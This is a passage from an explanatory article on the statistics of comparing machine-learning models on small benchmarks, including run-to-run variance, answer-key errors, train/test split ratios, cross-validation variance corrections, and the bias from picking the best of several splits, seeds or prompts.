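| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Starting model | 20.7% | 8.7% |
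| LIMR | Reinforcement | 30.7% (+10.0) | 7.8% (−0.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting model | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| OpenThinker | Worked solutions | 30.5% (+18.2) | 26.0% (+18.7) |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests, but these gains almost entirely disappeared. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both AIME exams, as did OpenThinker's, which came from training on worked solutions written by a stronger model.

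Hochlehnert and colleagues take the smaller gains on AIME 2025 as a sign that reinforcement learning had overfitted the models to older tests. The evidence is strong for LIMR, whose ten-point gain vanished, but weak for FastCuRL, whose gain fell from 7.6 to 4.7 points. That drop of 2.9 points is about as large as its run-to-run standard error. FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2025 is more than twice its run-to-run standard error, so the model is probably better than its starting point on those 30 questions.

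### Measurements on newer models

Newer models' scores still vary across identical runs. The table gives the standard deviation of these scores in four studies from 2026.

| Test | Items | Runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEPToolBench, particle physics software | 28 | 5 | 1.3 on average, 2.8 at most |
| GateTruth, chip design code | 60 | 3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| AA-LCR-Ar, one of the Arabic tests for Jais 3 | 100 | 3 | 3.1 on average, 4.2 at most |
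| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |

*GateTruth* (2026) measured three Anthropic models, and its standard deviations are rough because each comes from three runs. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-language models, found that almost 90% of its results varied by less than a point, and the exceptions were mostly small tests. *HEPToolBench 1.2* concludes that its repeated runs do not support ranking models that are only one or two passes apart.

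The SWE-bench Verified figures come from Bjarnason and colleagues. In each of their setups, the best of the ten runs beat the worst by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by three points or more about one time in six. By comparison, the typical record-breaking gain was 0.8 points. Agents may vary so much because their tasks take many steps. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agent then followed a different plan.

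### Hardware and settings

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters with different GPUs and memory. On AIME 2024, average accuracy differed between clusters by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of this is run-to-run variation. If the standard deviation of a single run is 6 points, the averages of five sets of ten runs would typically span about 4 points even on identical machines. The 8-point gap is larger than that, but it was the largest among several models.

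For agents, the machine can affect the result more directly, because a task may fail when it runs out of memory or time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. Scores differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the fewest resources (p < 0.01). In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processors and memory allowed for each task.

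The limit on answer length can matter as much as the hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B up to 32,768 tokens per answer and measured 28.7% on AIME 2024. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, allowed the same model 8,192 tokens and measured 17.5%. Other settings may have differed too, but a short limit cuts off long solutions before the model reaches an answer. A new model tested at the longer limit and compared with the 17.5% figure would start with an advantage of about 11 points.

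More runs do not remove error caused by hardware differences. If model A always runs on one cluster and model B on another, the average of a thousand runs still includes the difference between the clusters. Running both models on the same machines with suitable settings removes most of this difference.

### Retraining with a new seed

The seeds in all these experiments affect only how a trained model samples its answers. Retraining with a new seed produces a different model, with its own strengths and weaknesses.

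Sampling many answers from the released DeepScaleR model and its starting point, using different seeds, is enough to show that the released model is better. Showing that DeepScaleR's training method is better would require training several models with it, each with a different seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested one released copy of each model, so their results support the first claim but provide little evidence about the second.

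Suppose retraining changes a model's accuracy by a standard deviation of 2 points, and a team trains one model with each of two methods. The difference between the models then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points from training alone. Even if each model answered unlimited questions unlimited times, the gap would have to exceed 5.5 points to show a significant difference between the methods. With five models per method, 2.5 points would be enough, provided the team knows the standard deviation and reports each method's average accuracy rather than its best model's.

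Few developers can afford to train a large model five times, and measurements of how much language models vary between training runs are scarce. Sida Wang lists training seeds as a source of noise but does not measure their effect separately. The 2.7% disagreement between Khan and Kumar's retrained customer-support systems would amount to one or two answers on a 50-item test.

### Wrong answer keys and grading errors

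One wrong answer key can change the lead by two items. Suppose the key is wrong on one of the five items where only A was marked correct, and B gave the true answer. Correcting the key takes a point from A and gives one to B, so the two models tie at 40. If 2% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a 50-item test has one wrong key on average and a 64% chance of at least one.

Repeated runs can't reveal a wrong key, because the same answer gets the same mark every time. A paired test can't either, because it is calculated as if every mark were correct. Wrong keys tend to lower the better model's score more, because that model more often gives the true answer and has it marked wrong. They matter most when scores are close to 100%. The leading models on GPQA Diamond have only nine to eleven answers marked wrong, so a few bad keys could account for a large part of their remaining errors and for the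 whole gap between them.

In coding tests, automatic checks and the machine that runs them serve as the answer key, and they can also be wrong. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that version 2.1, released in May 2026, changed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The largest improvements came on tasks that had failed because outside software had changed, the machine had the wrong resources, or the instructions did not match the checks. Some tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares 14 combinations of agent and model on the two versions. Most scored higher after the changes, and one gained 12.1 points, or about 11 tasks. The changes did not help every combination equally, so they could also alter the ranking.

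Another audit found an even higher rate. According to Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026), the company Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, graded roughly a third of attempts incorrectly. Datacurve published the audit alongside its own competing benchmark, so the result calls for some caution. These rates apply to coding tasks with complicated setups, and a multiple-choice test has fewer ways to go wrong.

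The grading itself can also vary. LeetCode rejects programs that run too slowly, which happened to 7.3% of the answers in Zhou and colleagues' study, and the same program may pass on one submission and fail on the next. In mathematics, exact-match software may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Such errors can consistently favour one model if the other tends to write answers in a form the software doesn't recognise.

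Developers sometimes leave items out. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that, because of technical difficulties, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. A model that solved 70% of the 477 could have scored from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

On a small test, it takes an expert little work to find out whether A's lead comes from a mistake in the answer key. If each question has one true answer, the 36 items that both A and B got right can't affect the lead, because both models gave the same answer and correcting the key would change their scores equally. That leaves 14 items to check, the eight discordant ones and the six that both models got wrong, where one of them may have given the true answer.

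## How the split ratio and the choice of split affect a comparison

A team that trains its own models has to draw its training and test items from the same pool. If it has 200 labelled items, the share it holds out for testing determines both how precisely it can measure a model and how many items are left for training.

| Held out | Test items | Training items | One item (points) | Standard error at 80% accuracy (points) | Smallest lead that can be significant (points) |
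|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 180 | 5 | 8.9 | 30 |
| 20% | 40 | 160 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15 |
| 30% | 60 | 140 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 1 | 4.0 | 6 |

The last column shows a lead of six items, the smallest that can have a p-value below 0.05 on the exact McNemar test. A two-item lead is ten percentage points in the top row and two in the bottom row, but it is no stronger evidence in the top row.

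### What a larger test set costs

If the team increases the test set from 20 items to 100, the standard error falls by more than half, but the training set shrinks from 180 items to 100, which usually makes the model worse. If the team retrains on all 200 items after settling on a method, the tested model will also be worse than the one the team ends up using.

Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, measured both sides of this trade-off on 20,640 rows of Californian housing data, where the task was to predict a district's typical house value. At each of four ratios, they made 50 random splits and trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees. The table shows mean squared errors, so lower is better.

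| Held out | Test rows | Median error | Gap between best and worst split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,064 | 0.203 | 0.060 |
| 20% | 4,128 | 0.205 | 0.041 |
| 30% | 6,192 | 0.210 | 0.035 |
| 40% | 8,256 | 0.213 | 0.024 |

From the first row to the last, the training data shrank by a third, the median error rose by 5%, and the gap between the best and worst split fell by 60%. With only 180 training items, removing a third of them would probably increase the error more.

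Part of that 60% drop reflects overlap between test sets rather than greater precision. Four times as many test rows should halve the gap, but it shrank by a factor of 2.5. Raste and colleagues point out that larger test sets overlap more. Two random test sets that each hold 40% of the data share 40% of their rows on average, which makes their scores more similar. Size and overlap together give an expected factor of about 2.4. The spread across random splits of one dataset therefore understates how much a score would vary on entirely new data, and the understatement grows with the test share.

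The ratio can also change which of two methods does better. *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting* (Joseph, 2022) compared four methods for predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. All four made larger errors with a 50:50 split than with 90:10. Kernel ridge regression seemed the best choice at both ratios, but Gaussian process regression beat random forests at 90:10 and lost to them at 50:50. Some methods need more data than others to do well, so a ranking from 100 training items may not hold for 180.

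A developer who tests a finished language model without training it avoids this trade-off. Testing on all 200 items lowers the standard error at 80% accuracy to 2.8 points, and setting aside ten items for developing the prompt would raise it only to 2.9. But a fair comparison with a model trained on 160 of the items can use only the other 40, because the trained model has already seen the answers to the 160.

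### Validation items and test items do different jobs

A 64:16:20 split of 200 items gives 128 for training, 32 for validation and 40 for testing. The team uses the validation items to choose between versions of its model and the test items to measure the version it chose, so the size of each set affects how well it can do that step.

Suppose the team has two versions that disagree on 16% of questions, and one is truly four points better. With 32 validation items, the team picks the better version about 71% of the time, if it breaks ties by tossing a coin. With 100 items, that rises to about 84%. Picking the wrong version lowers accuracy by four points, so the average loss is about 1.2 points with 32 items and 0.6 with 100. If the 68 extra items came out of the training set, and removing them lowered the model's accuracy by more than 0.6 points, the larger validation set would do more harm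 than good.

A test set that is too small doesn't make the model any worse. It only leaves the team unsure how good the model is.

Kearns, in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, analysed the validation share mathematically. (He uses "cross validation" for choosing between models with a single held-out set.) A learner has m examples and must decide how many parameters its model should have. It trains a model of each size on part of the data and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the remaining share, γ (gamma). Leaving out constants, Kearns approximates the error of the chosen model by the smallest value, over all numbers of parameters d, of

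best possible error with d parameters + √( d / ((1 − γ)m) ) + √( log m / (γm) )

The first square root accounts for the error from training on fewer examples and grows with γ. The second accounts for the error from choosing with few validation examples and shrinks as γ grows.

Kearns tested different validation shares on an artificial problem. He divided the line from 0 to 1 into equal segments with alternating labels and had a program learn the pattern from 5,000 examples, 30% of them mislabelled. With ten segments, any validation share between 10% and 50% worked about equally well, because a pattern this simple needs few training examples. With 100 segments, a 50% share was clearly too large. A share of about 10% was close to the best for 10, 100 and 500 segments.

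Holding out 10% for validation gives 500 examples from a dataset of 5,000 but only 20 from a dataset of 200. With 20 examples, the team in the example would pick the better version only two times in three. Kearns's 10% is a reasonable default for thousands of examples, but his experiment does not support using it on a few hundred.

Isabelle Guyon derived a similar rule in 1997, in which the best validation share is inversely proportional to the square root of a measure of the model's complexity. Quadrupling the complexity therefore halves the share.

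### Why 80:20 does not suit every dataset

The precision of a test depends on the number of test items, not on their share of the data. *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues, 1998) recommends at least 10,000 independent test characters, for example 100 from each of 100 writers, for a program that reads handwriting and gets about 1% of characters wrong. Such a program would make about 100 errors on the test, as many as a model that gets 20% of items wrong would make on 500 items. If 500 items are enough for that model, an 80:20 split of 200 items gives far too few test items (40), while the same split of 200,000 gives 40,000, which is 80 times as many as necessary.

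Joseph traces the popularity of 80:20 to the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 80% of effects come from 20% of causes, which has nothing to do with measuring models. He then derives a ratio for linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of p features and the p weights are the parameters. His criterion is the average of the squared test error. That average is large if the model had too little data to learn from, and also if the test set is so small that the measured error jumps around. For a large dataset of N rows with a test share of γ, it is proportional to

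1 + 2p / (N(1 − γ)) + 2 / (Nγ)

The middle term comes from estimating p parameters on the training rows, and the last from measuring the error on the test rows. Their sum is smallest when

(1 − γ) / γ = √p

so the best ratio of training to test data is √p to 1. That is 50:50 for one parameter, 80:20 for 16 and 90:10 for 81. Applying the rule a second time, to divide the training data into training and validation sets, gives 64:16:20 for 16 parameters. The concrete data called for a regression with 41 parameters and hence a test share of 13.5%, which Joseph lowered to 10% in case the true relationship was more complicated.

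The recommended test share doesn't depend on the number of rows, N, because a larger dataset shrinks both errors at the same rate. With 16 parameters, the rule gives a 20% test share for both 200 rows and 200,000. The rule balances the two errors but can't make either small, so a test on the 40 items held out from 200 rows is still as imprecise as the first table shows.

It is also unclear what p should be for a language model. Taken literally, the rule would give a model with seven billion parameters about 84,000 training items for every test item. Joseph replies that training methods restrict such models so heavily that their effective number of parameters may be small. That is plausible, but a team with 200 labelled texts has no easy way to find that effective number.

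A different criterion gives a very different ratio. Dubbs (2021) also studied linear regression, but looked for the split that brings the measured test error closest to the true level of noise in the data. Once the model is good enough for that, further training data add little, and more test data keep helping. With m rows and n features, the best training set for very large m has about

(2n + n²)^(1/3) × m^(2/3) rows

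For five features, Dubbs's more exact formula assigns about 85 of 200 rows (43%) to training, but only about 32,000 of a million (3%). Joseph's rule assigns 69% to training in both cases.

Joseph lists other researchers' recommended test shares of 25–50%, one-third and one-half. The recommendations differ mostly because the split serves different purposes. A larger training set helps produce a good model but leaves less data for measuring its performance precisely. *PRAISE* (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using published AI models for scientists who don't program, still describes 80:20 and 64:16:20 as the conventional splits and notes that there is no consensus.

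### Cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation, a team uses every item for both training and testing. It divides the data at random into k equal groups, called folds. With 200 items and five folds of 40, it trains a model on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this with a new model until each fold has been the test set once. Each item is then tested once, on a model that did not train on it, so one item is worth 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, as on a test of 200 items.

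The five fold scores are not independent measurements. Any two of the training sets share 120 of their 160 items, so an odd item that misleads the model does so in four of the five rounds. Each item also affects the scores both as a test item in one round and as a training item in the other four.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can estimate the variance of a k-fold cross-validation result without bias for every kind of data. The variance has three components: how much errors vary from item to item, how correlated errors are within a fold because they come from the same model, and how correlated errors are between folds because the training sets overlap. A single cross-validation doesn't provide enough information to separate these components. Formulas that ignore the overlap can greatly underestimate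 the variance.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, offer an approximate correction for a closely related procedure, in which a team makes J random splits and averages the results. Let V be the variance of a single result, ρ (rho) the correlation between any two results, and S² the variance that the team observes among its J results. On average,

S² = V(1 − ρ)

variance of the mean = V × ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/J )

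Dividing the second line by the first shows that the variance of the mean is S² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)). The usual formula, S²/J, is correct only if ρ is zero. Since ρ is hard to estimate, Nadeau and Bengio substitute the test share. If a result depended only on which items were in the test set, that would be the right value, because it is the average overlap between two random test sets. With n₁ training items and n₂ test items, ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes n₂/n₁, and

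corrected standard error = S × √( 1/J + n₂/n₁ )

Suppose a team compares two training methods on ten random 160/40 splits of its 200 items. The first method leads by four points on average, and the lead has a standard deviation of five points across splits. The usual standard error is 5/√10 = 1.6 points, which gives a p-value of 0.03. The corrected standard error is 5 × √(0.1 + 0.25) = 3.0 points, which raises the p-value to 0.21.

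Without the correction, the team could make almost any lead significant by adding splits. With a hundred splits of the same average and spread, the standard error would be 0.5 points by the usual formula but 2.5 by the corrected one. Adding more splits would never bring the corrected figure below 2.5 points, because the team still has only 200 items.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on 500 small datasets of 300 examples each, drawn from a collection of 20,000 examples of printed letters. They compared two simple learning methods at a 10% significance threshold. The uncorrected test had what they call a "ridiculously high" rate of false positives, while the corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly below. Making more than 15 splits added little power.

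A paired test on a single split also gave too many false positives in this experiment. Such tests, including McNemar's, do not account for how the two models might have differed if trained on other items.

The substitute for ρ is a guess, and Nadeau and Bengio warn that the result may be too large or too small. For five-fold cross-validation, the same factor makes the standard error 1.5 times the usual one. That is a reasonable rough adjustment, but Bengio and Grandvalet's proof rules out an exact one.

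### The same ratio with different items

Even with the ratio fixed, the result depends on which items end up in the test set. As an example in their 2019 guide to machine learning for researchers in public administration, Anastasopoulos and Whitford trained a program to recognise tweets in which US federal agencies present themselves as honest, caring or flexible. They used 140 labelled tweets for training and another 60 for testing, and reported a precision (the share of flagged tweets that belong to the category) of 86.7%.

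To find out how much the published precision depended on the split, de Vos and Verberne (2021), in *Small data problems in political research*, repeated the experiment with 1,000 random 140/60 splits and changed nothing else. Precision ranged from 30% to 100%, with a mean of 67% and a standard deviation of 14 points. Only six splits matched or exceeded the published figure.

Much of the spread comes from how few tweets the program flagged in each test set. A test set of 60 has about 25 tweets in the category, and the program found 30% of them on average, so it flagged only about 11 tweets, about seven of them correctly. The standard error of a 67% score on 11 items is 14 points, the same as the spread De Vos and Verberne observed. They take the spread as a sign that the program itself changes a great deal from split to split, but a program that never changed would have had nearly as wide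 a range. The published 86.7% is probably 13 right out of 15.

Their stronger argument against the program is that it had very little text to learn from. The original study removed common and rare words from the tweets, which in so small a collection left only 70 of the 1,473 different words. Of the labelled tweets, 15% had no words left and another 24% had only one. When Anastasopoulos and Whitford then ran the program on 26,402 further tweets, a quarter had no words left, and the program put all of those empty tweets in the category. De Vos and Verberne tried six other ways of preparing the text, but precision remained low and just as erratic. They conclude that the task needs at least ten times as many labelled tweets.

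The results in *Event Detection with Neural Networks* (Orr, Tadepalli and Fern, 2018) let us compare the effect of the split with that of the training seed. The task is to find words that report an event, such as an attack or an arrest, and to name the type of event. The dataset has 599 documents, and since 2013 nearly all researchers have used the same split of 529 for training, 30 for validation and 40 for testing. The score is F1, which combines precision with the share of events found.

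Orr and colleagues trained each of six models 20 times on the standard split, with a new seed each time. They then trained the models on ten random splits of the same sizes.

| Model | Mean F1, standard split | Standard deviation over seeds | Mean F1, random splits | Standard deviation over splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-GRU A | 69.2 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 2.59 |
| DAG-GRU B | 68.4 | 0.96 | 68.4 | 2.63 |
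| GRU | 68.0 | 0.86 | 66.6 | 2.60 |
| CNN+LSTM | 66.4 | 1.32 | 66.3 | 2.83 |
| DAG-LSTM | 65.2 | 0.94 | 67.3 | 2.00 |
| CNN | 64.7 | 1.38 | 65.4 | 2.22 |

For the GRU model, the standard deviation tripled from 0.86 to 2.60 points. DAG-LSTM rose from fifth place to third. DAG-GRU A, the team's new model, had a significant lead over its simpler variant B on the standard split, but the lead disappeared on the random splits.

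One reason is that the 40 standard test documents are all newswire articles, while the full dataset also includes blogs and other informal writing, which are harder. Each random split puts a different mixture of these in the test set. Running 20 seeds on the standard split could not show the effect of the mixture, because every run used the same 40 articles.

Orr and colleagues also report that the confidence intervals of all six models overlap on the random splits. This overlap doesn't prove that the models perform equally well, especially if they ran on the same ten splits, as the description suggests. A split with many blogs would then have lowered all six scores.

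Raste and colleagues observed such shared effects in their data on bicycle rentals, where three of ten random splits gave the lowest errors for all four algorithms and another split gave the highest errors for all four. On the housing data, the gradient boosting model's error varied over a range nearly six times as wide when they changed the split as when they changed the training seed, even with more than 4,000 test rows. They recommend using the same splits for every algorithm in a comparison. If the developers of two models report scores from different random splits, part of the difference between the scores comes from the difference between the test sets.

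### Standard splits or random splits

A standard split tests every model on the same items, but a model's lead may depend on peculiarities of those items. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, examined this for part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. They chose nine taggers from 2000 to 2018, each reported as the best of its time on a standard split of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Three no longer ran properly. The other six scored close to their published figures and ranked in the published order.

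The test set has 129,654 words, so most differences between the taggers were significant. The Stanford tagger scored 97.35% and an older tagger, LAPOS, scored 97.22%, a difference of about 170 words. Gorman and Bedrick then retrained all six taggers on 20 random splits with the same 80:10:10 ratio, and did the same on OntoNotes, a version of the articles with more carefully checked labels. The table shows the number of splits, out of 20, on which the newer tagger was significantly better.

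| Older and newer tagger | Original labels | OntoNotes labels |
|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 20 | 20 |

Most of the ranking stayed the same, but the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS did not hold. Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford tagger is "overfit to the standard split", and they recommend that anyone claiming a new best result also test their system on random splits.

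The count of one in 20 makes the lead look somewhat weaker than it was. Because they ran 20 tests per comparison, Gorman and Bedrick used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A lead could therefore pass at 0.05 on the standard split and fail with the same p-value on a random one. With the original labels, the Stanford tagger scored below LAPOS on only two of the 20 splits. With the OntoNotes labels it scored below on 14, which is better evidence that the lead was an accident of the data. (Neither count works as 20 coin tosses, because the splits overlap.)

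All the taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick attribute this to random splitting scattering sentences from the same article across the training and test sets. For example, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article of the standard split but only once in the test set. A random split would probably put some of those 15 occurrences in the test set, where they would be easy for a tagger that had learned the word from the others.

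Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, reply that this makes random splits misleading, because users want a tagger to work on new articles and a random split tests it on sentences from articles it has partly seen. They tested models for seven language tasks on random splits and on new data of the same general kind, such as articles from another news agency or headlines from a later year. They also built "adversarial" splits, in which the test items are close together and as far as possible from the training items.

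The table covers six of the tasks. It gives the percentage of a simple baseline's errors that the model eliminated, so higher is better.

| Task | Random splits | Adversarial splits | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.2 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| Word classification | 52.7 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Detecting swapped words | 80.8 | 70.6 | 45.0 |
| Headline writing | 9.5 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Emoji prediction | 12.5 | −4.0 | 9.1 |
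| News classification | 68.1 | 63.4 | 61.8 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new data in every row, and also on the seventh task, translation quality estimation. Adversarial splits typically gave closer estimates, but still overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks.

Overestimated scores can distort a comparison when the overestimate differs between models. Søgaard and colleagues showed this by removing the final layer of their part-of-speech tagger, which checks whether neighbouring labels fit together. Removing it lowered the tagger's score from 96.2 to 95.2 on random splits, but raised it from 92.7 to 93.0 on articles from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

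They propose that benchmarks have several independent test sets, collected from different sources or at different times. Where that is too expensive, they prefer several biased splits to several random ones. A biased split might be adversarial, for example, or put the longest sentences in the test set.

The two teams want to generalize to different populations of items. Random splits show whether a lead would hold on another sample from the same collection, and the Stanford tagger's lead mostly did not. They can't show whether it would hold on text from a different source, because every item comes from the same one. For claims about language in general, Søgaard and colleagues have the better argument, although part of the drop in their tagging result may be because different people labelled the new articles.

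Their proposal is hard to carry out with 200 items. Five test sets of 40, one from each source, would each have a standard error of 6.3 points at 80% accuracy, so only a large difference between sources would be visible. But if model A led on four sources and trailed badly on the fifth, the team would at least learn where to collect more items, which it could not learn from a single random test set of 40.

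## Choosing the split or the model after seeing the results

A team that can draw one random split can as easily draw ten and report the one on which its model did best. Teams make similar choices among seeds, prompts and models. Each score may be a fair measurement by itself, but the highest of several overestimates accuracy on average.

### The highest of several noisy scores

When a team measures two equally accurate versions of a model, the higher score tends to overestimate their true accuracy. The higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the difference between them. The average is unbiased, but the added half is never negative. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the overestimate averages σ/√π, or 0.56σ.

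With k independent scores, the chance that all of them are less than x standard deviations above the true value is Φ(x)ᵏ, where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve below x. Writing φ(x) for the height of the curve, the expected highest score is

∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

standard deviations above the true value. This is 1.16 for five scores, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. It grows slowly after that, to 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

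### Ten test sets from one pool

Take a pool of 250 items and two finished models that are equally accurate on it. A alone is right on 20 items and B alone on another 20, so 16% are discordant. A team that favours A draws 50 items at random as a test set. A's lead on such a set averages zero, with a standard deviation of

√( 50 × 0.16 × 200/249 ) = 2.5 items

The factor 200/249 accounts for the team drawing without replacement from a limited pool. If the two models are equally good and the team draws ten test sets and keeps the one that favors A most, A's expected lead is 1.54 × 2.5, or 3.9 items, which is nearly eight percentage points.

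| Test sets drawn | A's average lead on the best one (items) | Chance that at least one puts A ahead by two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 48% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 80% |
| 10 | 3.9 | 96% |
| 20 | 4.7 | 99.8% |

The normal curve is an approximation, because a lead is always a whole number of items. An exact count of all possible samples also gives 3.9 items for ten test sets, and the percentages in the table come from that count. The test sets share ten items on average, but this does not affect the result. The pool and the models' answers are fixed, so each draw is independent of the others. If the team retrained the models for every split, the training would add variation and the best lead would usually be larger.

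An ordinary p-value calculated on the chosen split is invalid because it is the probability of such a lead on one split, not on the best of ten. Suppose the best split has eight discordant items, and A alone answers six of them correctly. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.29. But with two equally good models, the best of ten splits shows a lead of four items or more 58% of the time.

A test that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time on one split will do so at least once in ten independent splits 40% of the time. The exact test has an error rate below 5% on small test sets. In this example, it wrongly finds a significant difference, in favor of one model or the other, on 0.9% of single splits and on at least one split in 9% of groups of ten splits. Trying ten splits therefore still makes the error rate almost ten times higher.

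### How it happens without intent

A team can favor its model without deliberately trying ten splits. Suppose it finds that A trails B on the first test set, investigates, notices that the set has many unusually long questions, and draws a more "representative" one. If A had been ahead, the team would not have investigated. When the two models are equally good, redrawing once whenever A trails gives A an average lead of one item and raises its chance of leading by two or more from 28% to 39%.

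In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem "the garden of forking paths". They argued that multiple comparisons can matter even when researchers chose their hypothesis in advance and ran only one analysis, if different data would have led them to a different analysis. In the example, the team compared the models on only two test sets and had a sensible reason for replacing the first, but it would have kept a set with the same flaw if that set had favoured A.

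*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses an older demonstration, Freedman's paradox, to introduce its own work. An analyst starts with many variables unrelated to the outcome, keeps those that look significant, and fits a regression to them on the same data. The regression then shows significant relationships, although none exist.

### What a team can choose without spoiling the test

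A test score is unbiased if nobody used the test items to choose what it measures.

| Choice | Results used to choose | Is the reported test score unbiased? |
|---|---|---|
| Split or split ratio | Test | No |
| Best of several runs of one model | Test | No |
| Training seed or checkpoint | Validation | Yes, for that trained model |
| Prompt | Validation | Yes, for the model with that prompt |
| Best of many models | Test | No |

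A team that changes the split after seeing the results has no untouched test score, because it used those results to choose the test set. If the team can also change the split ratio, there is another problem, because small test sets produce the most extreme percentages. With the pool of 250, A's lead has a standard deviation of 3.1 points on 100 test items, 5.1 on 50 and 7.6 on 25, so a team looking for the largest lead will usually find it on the smallest test set.

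Readers can't tell from a result on a single split how many others were tried first, if any. In the tweet experiment that de Vos and Verberne repeated, only six of 1,000 random splits matched the published precision. At that rate, the chance of matching it is 0.6% with one random split, 6% with the best of ten and 45% with the best of a hundred.

**Seed or checkpoint.** Reporting the best of ten runs of the same finished model selects only for luck. If the model's scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points from run to run, the best run overstates its accuracy by 5.4 points on average.

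Choosing among training seeds can bring a real gain, because the models themselves differ. If retraining has a standard deviation of 2 points, as assumed earlier, and the team could measure each model perfectly, the best of five would be 2.3 points better than average, and the gain would also appear on an untouched test. But comparing this model with a single model from a rival method would be unfair. The same applies to choosing among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) treats stopping training when the validation score looks best as another case of choosing among models on reused data.

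Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 50 validation items, and the prompts' true accuracies average 78% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance difference between two prompts is typically 5.7 points, as it was for A and B, which corresponds to an independent error of 4.0 points for each. The combined standard deviation is √(2² + 4²) = 4.5 points, so the highest of the ten scores will be about 6.9 points above average, or 85%.

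Only a fifth of that advantage is real, because true differences account for 4 (2²) of the total variance of 20. The chosen prompt's true accuracy is therefore about 79.4%, which is also the score to expect on average from an untouched test set. Tuning raised true accuracy by 1.4 points, but the validation score overstates it by 5.5 points.

Trying a hundred prompts would raise the real gain to 2.2 points and the overstatement to 9.0. Testing the original ten prompts on 200 validation items instead would give nearly the same real gain, with an overstatement of only 2.2 points.

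If twenty equally good models answered the same 50 items, their accuracies would typically span about 15 percentage points, and the top model would get nearly four more items right than the average. Comparing every pair would take 190 tests, and at a 5% error rate, an average of nine or ten would show a significant difference by chance.

This assumes that nobody uses earlier scores to build later models. When developers do, the bias can grow much faster. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an extreme case for true-or-false items. An attacker submits random answer sheets, keeps the ones that score above 50%, and for each item takes the majority answer among them. A hundred submissions on 50 items would be enough to score about 80% on those items without reading the questions, but the attacker would still score 50% on any other items.

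For models chosen in advance, the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of items. Under the attack, it grows as √(k/n). Honest developers learn something from each score but aren't trying to reconstruct the answers, so their largest error falls somewhere in between. *train test split* (2025) shows overfitting from repeated use of 100 simulated test items, even though the outcome depends on only three variables.

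Small test sets can be used thousands of times. The ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning puzzles, has a private test set of 100 tasks. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the competition's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on that set by 2024, and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. The risk remains even if the tasks are kept secret, because each reported score reveals a little information about them.

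### Fixing the plan and reporting everything

The easiest remedy is to choose the split, the ratio and the comparison before anyone sees a result. This takes no computing time, but the team has to keep the split even if it turns out to be unlucky. The plan also has to cover the reasons for excluding items or redrawing the set. Otherwise, the problem with the long questions in the earlier example could still occur.

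Reporting every split removes the selection, but each split requires new training runs, and the average needs the corrected standard error from Nadeau and Bengio. For finished models, it is better to test on all 250 items, because the average score over many random test sets approaches the score on the whole pool. In the example, this gives a 20–20 tie.

Nested cross-validation keeps selection and measurement apart when data are scarce. With 200 items and ten possible settings, a team would:

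1. Set aside one of five outer folds, 40 items, for testing.
2. Compare the ten settings by five-fold cross-validation on the other 160.
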